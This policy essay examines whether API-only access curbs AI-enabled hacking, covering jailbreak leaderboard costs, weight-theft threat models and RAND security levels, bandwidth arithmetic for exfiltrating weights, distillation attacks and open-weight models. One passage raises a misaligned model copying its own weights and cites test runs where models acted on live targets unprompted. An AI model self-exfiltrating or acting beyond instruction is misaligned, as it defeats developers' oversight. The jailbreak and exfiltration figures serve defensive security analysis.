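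That answer depends on the provider being able to read the requests. The people behind the chikungunya application had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of the content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks it was using new subscriptions under new identities, and its customers still reached Claude through services that kept no records. Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 should close this gap for its strongest public model, but the gap remains for older models.

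Anthropic can also require suspicious customers to verify their identity. This will stop some resellers, though probably not the best organised. One Russian-speaking criminal group had already automated the process of getting past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a then-unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed. A stolen account with vetted access would be far more valuable to attackers than an ordinary one.

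### The cost of a jailbreak at different companies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their monitoring than a customer would need to know, but other APIs may not have defences like theirs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four companies' leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026. They tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas.

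| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | From 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

At these prices, a novice with $1,000 could afford several jailbreaks of Grok or Gemini. The costs are averages across all areas, so a jailbreak for hacking alone might cost more or less. Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. When experts chose the combinations, the share of attempts that produced a universal jailbreak rose from about 6% to 77% for Grok but stayed at zero for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

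Jailbreaking those two models may still be possible despite the zeros, because Timm and colleagues used fixed attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. They left out more powerful methods that adjust to the model's responses, which a well-funded team would use. The results also measure only whether a jailbreak worked, not whether the provider would have closed the account the next day. A company that did badly on this test could still catch people afterwards, but it would rely much more on its slower checks.

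Differences between companies matter because attackers can switch to another company's model. The developer of the platform behind the chikungunya request built a system that used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A careful provider can keep attackers from using its own model's abilities, but this prevents little harm if a less careful competitor offers a model nearly as capable.

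### Attackers who give up, attackers caught late and attackers nobody sees

Monitoring probably deters novices most, because they are more likely to ask openly for the help they need. Direct evidence of deterrence is scarce, because people who give up seldom explain why. Anthropic observed employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that was trying to copy models' hacking abilities, abandon Fable 5 for an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. It also found a researcher doing dangerous work on bird flu entirely with two of its weakest models, after its classifiers had blocked such work on the stronger ones. In both cases, people responded to the safeguards by switching models and continuing their work.

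Professional criminals and state groups are harder to discourage. Providers seem to catch at least some of their large campaigns, usually after the first victims have lost data. Late detection still helps against espionage, because a victim can shut the intruders out and change its passwords, which limits what they take next. It may help less against a worm, which could do most of its damage before anyone traces it to an AI account.

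For worms, then, the provider has to notice the attacker before the exploit is finished. If the exploit takes a lone hacker three months, as in Halstead and Righetti's scenario, even a provider that needs four weeks to find a stolen key might be in time. But the Chinese-speaking group found a dozen possible zero-days in one month, which suggests that stronger models could make the work much faster. Monitoring would then have to become faster too.

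Some skilled attackers may never attract attention. A professional who already knows how to build an exploit might use a stolen account to ask a few questions a day that a software engineer could plausibly ask. Others can keep the revealing parts of their work away from the provider. LB.ua reports that criminal and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there, and that a Chinese espionage group was involved in one case. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish only the cases that they or somebody else noticed, so nobody can tell from their reports how common these attackers are.

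## The view that API-only access protects only while the weights stay secret

A provider can watch and ban attackers only while they need its servers, and someone who has copied the weights doesn't need them. Many of Halstead and Righetti's respondents worried about such a theft. The argument behind the worry has four premises:

1. API-only access restrains attackers only if every usable copy of the model stays behind the API.
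2. Some states want the strongest models' weights enough to mount large operations to steal them.
3. The leading developers' present security would not stop such an operation.
4. Whoever steals the weights can run the model with nobody watching.

People who accept all four can still favour API-only access, because it may continue to stop anyone who can't steal the weights or get them from a thief. But they expect its value against the best attackers to depend on how well the company guards its computers and staff, and very little on its classifiers.

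A company has to guard more copies of a model than the ones that serve customers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a model may need protection: training, research, the company's own use, the public API, and installations run by another organisation. Researchers who adjust or test a model may work with copies that customers' requests never reach. If one of those copies is less well protected than the others, an attacker can steal that one.

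Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND cites costs of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides computing power, the thief needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the weights. The stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them.

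### Why a state might want the weights

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is writing a standard for protecting models against the most capable states. In the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are most concerned about models that can do AI research. Whoever holds such a model could use it to build better ones, so states have strong reasons to get it or to keep it from rivals.

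A state might also want a model for one particular ability. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah. In a joint statement with other US officials, the agency added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a stolen model could reproduce the discoveries, a state that had collected such data would have an immediate use for the model.

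Countries short of AI chips have a further motive to steal weights, because theft gives them a trained model without the chips needed to train it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

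A motive to steal model weights doesn't prove that anyone has tried. In 2024, the US government warned technology start-ups that foreign adversaries, including China, had stepped up their efforts to get confidential data, according to Babel's *FT*, but that warning covered much more than model weights.

### Thirty-eight kinds of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their suggestions with published cases to list 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. It sorts them into nine categories:

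- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

Spending more on one category doesn't make up for neglecting another. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND judged eight of the 38 kinds of attack probably infeasible for criminals and lone hackers but feasible for at least some states. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may not have prepared for those eight.

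RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, but a state can try repeatedly, and the company has to stop every attempt. If a state makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the company, so the true figure would probably be lower. Supporters of monitoring use the same arithmetic when they point out that an attacker using the API has to avoid detection on every request.

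The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. RAND suspects that its list understates the danger, partly because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What each security level demands

RAND divides attackers into five levels of operational capacity and defines a matching security level for each. A company reaches SL3, for example, when it can probably stop attackers at the third level. Each security level includes the measures from the levels below it.

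| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, records of who has access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying; approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
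| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in service; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, where security measures also begin to affect how everyone at the company works.

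The scale is less precise than it looks. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks but doesn't claim they form a complete standard, and it says judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top states' most important operations.

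### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, says they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what a company needs against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

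Gupta writes that the companies' present protection can deter cybercriminals. On RAND's scale, SL3 is meant to protect against cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, so a company just below it may be exposed to some criminal gangs and insiders as well as states. The exposure depends on which measures are missing, and neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah identifies them.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Gupta and Newsit report.

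Anthropic had already conceded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta's summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July. By Gupta's account, the company also said that it was investing in stronger protections but did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about its own protections is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The claim about its competitors is more convenient for Anthropic, which is also less able to judge their security than its own.

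These companies still seem better protected than the one in Halstead and Righetti's survey, whose SL2 protection a criminal gang might have got past.

The model itself could also be an insider. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the models it uses internally. According to ai.rud.is (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the live internet without a human telling it to. These runs make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model would steal its own weights, though they don't show that one would.

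### No confirmed theft from either company

The December rating describes how exposed the companies are. As Newmoney's *Financial Times* coverage points out, it does not mean that anyone has stolen a model. There appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has taken frontier weights from OpenAI or Anthropic.

RAND cites press reports that model weights leaked from Meta in March 2023 and from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and considers at least one of the two language models to have been among the strongest of its day. These cases show that a developer can't get leaked weights back, but they provide little evidence about whether a state could steal weights from a company trying hard to protect them.

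People who doubt that theft is likely can reasonably point to the lack of a confirmed case, but this is only weak evidence. Stealing weights does take a chain of successful steps, and the company might notice at several of them. But a state would have every reason to stay quiet about a theft so that it could keep using what it stole. The company itself might not know, since most intrusions by persistent, skilled attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND.

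The claim that a state could steal the weights today rests on expert judgement, Anthropic's admission, and break-ins at other organisations. RAND's examples of these break-ins include Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, all of which had invested heavily in security.

### Getting two terabytes out of the building

One of the defenders' best assets is the size of the file that holds the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying that at a steady 10 megabytes a second would take about 2.3 days.

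A security team that spots the transfer within a few hours can stop it while the thief has only a small part of the model, which is of little use alone. If the team checks its traffic records only once a week, the thief may have the whole model before anyone notices. The thief can also shrink the file first by storing the weights less precisely, which developers often do to make a model cheaper to run, though it lowers quality somewhat. At half a byte per weight, this model would take up 500 gigabytes and take about 14 hours to transfer.

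A hard limit on outbound traffic slows a theft even when nobody notices it. If the company capped all traffic leaving the protected area at about 63 kilobytes a second, copying out the full 2 terabytes would take a year. At six bytes per English word, that cap still allows around 10,000 words a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers reading a model's answers.

A popular API needs far more capacity. If 100,000 customers each receive ten words a second, their replies total about 6 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use that much capacity would have the weights in less than four days. The provider might limit each copy of the model separately. A copy serving 200 of those customers needs to send only 12 kilobytes a second, and at that rate the weights would take more than five years to steal. But serving all 100,000 customers takes 500 copies. A thief who controlled 100 of them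 could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in about 19 days, or in a little over six months if the thief used only a tenth of the capacity so that customers didn't notice a slowdown.

These numbers are made up and describe a simple text service, but they help explain why RAND's experts disagree about limits on output. Some called the limits extremely useful and said they needn't restrict legitimate work much, while others said they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different systems. Thiergart and colleagues say their own limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest ways to keep the outputs small, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer crosses the boundary. This is easier to arrange for a company's own researchers than for millions of customers.

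### Who could run a stolen model

Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte model needs at least 15 chips just to hold its weights. It needs more memory for the conversations it is handling. The 500-gigabyte version would need at least four chips.

Even a state with a severe chip shortage could find that many. If DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips had 141 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold more than 1,000 copies of the full model, and a hacking team might need only a few. The shortage would matter much more to a state that wanted to use the model across its economy or for large-scale AI research. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" with about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. A thief with DeepSeek's computing power would therefore have far less capacity to use the same model than OpenAI.

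Criminals could probably afford to run one too. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, 15 chips cost $1,080 a day. A lone professional hacker with $10,000 could run the full model for about nine days, or the smaller version for about five weeks. A criminal group with $1 million could run the full model for two and a half years. A hobbyist with $1,000 couldn't pay for a single day of the full model.

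Getting the weights is the difficult part for a criminal group, so the gap between SL2 and SL3 is important. A company that reaches SL3 but not SL4 can probably keep the weights from gangs. Some states could still steal them, but some of those states can already build elite exploits without AI. The theft would add more danger if a less capable state managed it, perhaps through an insider, and gained abilities it had lacked.

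A state might also keep a stolen model to itself, since sharing it would help rivals and could expose the operation. In that case, lone hackers would still have to use the API. But states lose secrets too, as the US National Security Agency did with the exploits later used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

### A stolen model gets old

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps improving its own version and its competitors catch up. Anyone who had stolen Claude Mythos when Anthropic previewed it would have held the company's best model for about two months, until Mythos 5 replaced it.

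Open-weight models also reduce what a thief gains. If they trail the frontier by about six months, as Halstead and Righetti estimate, a state that steals a model has roughly half a year before others can download something comparable. That is twice as long as a lone hacker in their scenario needs for an elite exploit, so a well-staffed team could do a lot of damage. A state that stayed inside the company's network could also take the next model.

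Imperfect security still has some value because models age. A company that can't keep a state out forever may delay the theft by six months, and defenders can use those months to fix the flaws the model would have found. If frontier models improve quickly, most of the harm a stolen model can do comes early, and a delay prevents much of it.

### Can a model be secure and still serve customers?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It wrote that no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using available products and standard industry methods. This is a problem for API-only access because an API has to be connected to the internet. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception for models in service, and it recommends developing special hardware to protect them.

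Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding customers from their SL5 network, which has no outside connections and no publicly accessible components. The network is for developing and training models and for the company's own use. Their main example is a developer close to fully automating its AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

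Inside the network, systems that handle the weights sit in what the draft calls weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and transfers too large for that limit must go on encrypted physical media. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the surrounding area without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. The draft also bans wireless devices there and requires shielding against electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the computers are doing.

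A company that followed this draft would protect its best model by denying outsiders API access to it. It could still sell a weaker model through an ordinary API. But a company that wants to sell its strongest model to the public would need protection that neither RAND nor the Task Force claims to have.

Even for internal use, the Task Force has not shown that SL5 is attainable. It wants developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. Its draft leaves large questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state. The chips aren't ready either. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a processor is using it, was the right next step. Two years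 later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, such as the dependence of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the host computer's processor for some of this protection. Manufacturers also don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

New security features take years to reach a chip, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If both timelines hold, the model that most needs SL5 could arrive before SL5 is ready. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but the Task Force says this doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

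### What stronger security costs

Rosen says better protection would require developers to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can access, all of which could slow research. OpenAI has already adopted some of these measures. Babel reports that OpenAI has restricted information about new projects since 2024. Staff developing its o1 model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI also keeps much of its technology on computers with no internet connection and protects its weights by blocking any internet connection it has not specifically approved.

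SL4 and SL5 would interfere much more. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. Better software could ease the conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. Under the Task Force's draft, though, researchers could no longer write and run code interactively in an enclave. They might also be unable to train one model across several distant sites, because the training data exchanged between sites would exceed the outbound limit.

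If only one company accepts these delays, it risks falling behind its competitors, whose models may be almost as useful to a thief. This strengthens Neuberger's case for making security compulsory. Rosen also wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, and RAND thinks SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. Rules in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to put faster research ahead of securing their weights.

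## The view that withholding weights delays attackers only briefly and burdens defenders

Attackers don't have to steal an API-only model if they can download another that does the same job. Such a model may appear soon, because other developers can copy many of the original's abilities by training on its answers. People who stress this think API-only access delays attackers by some months, and the provider doesn't control when the delay ends.

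They also think the delay hinders defenders more than attackers. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, buy access through someone else's account or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a free software library usually has only the lawful route, which means sending code to the provider, paying its prices and accepting its refusals. With a downloaded model, the volunteer could do the same work in private.

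### The open-weight letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land initially counted 77 signatories, and an August copy lists more than 200.

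The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models aren't safe by default, because people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure. The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace.

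The signatories give no figures for how much defenders gain, and many of them sell the chips and cloud services on which people run open models. They also ask for less than the view in this section might suggest, since they oppose a ban but don't ask any company to publish its strongest model. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their own strongest models closed.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale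 copying.

Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while the defence takes years. This is weaker evidence about hacking, since a software company can write and release a patch much faster than a country can vaccinate its population. Anthropic also has money at stake. The Next Web points out that it is the only company in the argument with a direct commercial injury, because the White House accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

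### Attackers who don't need the best model

In February 2026, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". Even if one company guards its model well, another may publish an equivalent, or someone may leak the guarded model or build a replica.

They have in mind a technically skilled criminal who wants money and is short of labour. Automation lets this person try thousands of targets and fail at most of them. An attempt that costs c and has probability p of earning V is profitable on average when pV is greater than c. If each success earns $1,000, attempts that cost $1 are profitable at any success rate above one in 1,000, so a second-rate model can be good enough.

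The argument is strongest for attacks on small, neglected systems. An elite exploit has to work on software that millions of people use and that well-paid teams have already searched for flaws. If those teams have also used the newest model, an attacker whose model is six months older may find no usable flaws left. The lag could therefore matter a great deal for worms, even if it hardly matters to an extortionist with a list of 10,000 small businesses.

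Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that are good at hacking, keep them inside audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. They don't conclude that developers should publish everything. Their plan would restrict access to the most dangerous systems while everyone prepares for attackers to have their own.

### How long the delay lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models take about four months to match the best closed ones. The lag in hacking ability may be a little longer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The institute's internal tests from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to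 ten months.

The Institute's evidence is better for narrow skills than for whole attacks. It has 70 narrow tasks, but for longer operations it has used only a few cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It also hasn't published a breakdown by model for the 2025 figure, so outsiders can't check how much the lag has shrunk.

Anthropic expected a longer delay for its own model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, it forecast that many other companies would have models as strong as Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That would be 8 to 14 months after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. Mythos may be harder to match than most models because it was such a large advance and because Anthropic kept it from the public, which left competitors with few of its answers to copy.

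Some competitors expected to be faster. Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of 2026, and 360 Technology, also Chinese, said it had built its own version of Mythos. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports both claims, which come from companies with products to promote.

Not everyone can immediately use a published model, either. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights 11 days later, but the company recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips. At $3 per chip per hour, this costs about $4,600 a day. A lone hacker with $10,000 could afford two days, while a criminal group with $1 million could afford seven months.

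Smaller models and paid hosting bring the price down. The AI Security Institute estimated that one attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices, would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures leave out the attacker's time and don't show that the models succeed equally often. But an attacker who doesn't need the strongest model can try about 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Opus. A company that hosts an open model could also monitor it for misuse, though customers who object can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

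### What hackers did with GLM-5.2

In mid-2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with abilities close to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and roughly half the running cost. In separate tests, the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it as good as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, so the lag on those tasks had almost disappeared.

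Within about a week, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios about these discussions, and screenshots showed that hackers sometimes only had to claim they were protecting a company. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said criminals could download the model and build their own tools for phishing and fraud, so they no longer had to buy specially made hacking models, jailbreaks or stolen API keys from each other.

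The strict safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made little difference to these attackers. It is less clear what the attackers achieved with the open model. Baker said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. His observation gives some support to both sides. Attackers switch to an open model as soon as a good one appears, but free access to it doesn't give ordinary criminals the skills of elite ones.

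Defenders used GLM-5.2 too, including Hugging Face, which turned to it during a break-in after commercial APIs had refused to analyse the evidence.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In distillation, a developer uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The developer writes many prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as fixing software, and collects the teacher's answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that it tends to give similar answers. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work and use the grades in training.

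The API makes this possible because the answers that customers pay for can also serve as training data. Even if a provider keeps its weights secret, a competitor can buy enough answers to imitate much of what the model does. Distillation isn't improper in itself. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the signatories of the open-weight letter urged policymakers not to confuse such uses with misappropriation.

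In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in violation of its terms. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

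Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer, and the individual prompts looked harmless. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

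Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested how well a provider could spot copying from the overall pattern of requests. Their program converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of 1,500 new requests with batches from ordinary customers. If S stands for the average similarity between pairs of requests, the distance between the two batches is

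S(new, new) + S(ordinary, ordinary) − 2 × S(new, ordinary).

The result is close to zero when both batches cover the same subjects in the same proportions, and it grows as the batches diverge. The program detected every batch that came entirely from a copier and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. It detected 59% of batches in which copiers sent only 5% of the requests.

These are good results, but the copying requests came from academic experiments, many built on encyclopedia text and reading-comprehension questions. A company that wants to copy programming skill can send much the same requests as real programmers. Even 0.3% adds up for a large provider. One that handles a billion requests a day would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate daily.

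### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

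The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If the agencies are right, some of what Moonshot copied from a closely guarded model was free to download less than two months after that model's launch. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by the middle of the year Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two models Graphistry had suspected.

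Some details of the advisory are unconvincing. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, though OpenAI had published its weights under a permissive licence. Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI, a US company, also trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

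The agencies want providers to check identities more carefully, share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Help Net Security also mentions limiting how much reasoning an answer reveals and moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The companies already test the answers they receive for signs of these measures and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

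Secretly giving worse answers to users suspected of copying a model could also hurt defenders. A security company that checks thousands of programs sends many repetitive requests, much as someone copying a model does. If the provider confuses the two, the company could receive faulty advice about its customers' software and have no reason to doubt it.

### What the student learns

The companies that Anthropic and the agencies accuse mostly wanted to copy skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools. These skills help with hacking even if nobody copies any exploits, because finding and exploiting flaws resembles other work with code. When a strict classifier blocks requests for exploits, it also keeps the answers out of a competitor's training data, which limits what the competitor's model can learn directly. Employees of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave up on Fable 5 for this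 reason.

A distilled model generally remains weaker than the model it was trained to copy. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign copiers couldn't replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Amodei agrees that distillation won't give China equal or better AI, but says it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones. Copiers also need advanced chips to distill models at scale. Both men have reasons to stress American superiority, though the measured lag of four to seven months is consistent with their claims.

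Someone who stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, including abilities the provider never offers to the public. Distilling a model means paying to train another one that only imitates the skills the distiller asked about, and the provider may notice. However, a state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, while several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models. Because anyone can download them, these distilled copies could reach far more attackers than a stolen model held by an intelligence agency.

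Anthropic doesn't expect the teacher's safeguards to survive the copying. The student picks up refusals only if its developer includes them in the training.

If Amodei is right about how much distillation helps, providers can affect how long the delay lasts. Better detection of distillation would leave open models further behind, and tighter chip controls might too.

### Who waits longest?

Commey's mathematical model of the dispute compares four policies: API-only access; a head start for selected defenders, followed by open weights; open weights with ordinary safeguards; and open weights with almost none. The model's three groups are sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and defenders.

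In Commey's model, while the weights stay closed, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute, by any route, at a constant rate. A group with a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey starts with rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

After a year of API-only access, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute for the model. Open release would have given the model to all of them, increasing the share with access to the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points among adversaries and 50 among defenders. Withholding the weights gives adversaries a head start whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they would get nearly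 the full benefit of open release.

Commey stresses that an advantage for adversaries isn't enough to make open release the better policy. In the simplest version of the model, open release is better than API-only access by

K + (H/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ).

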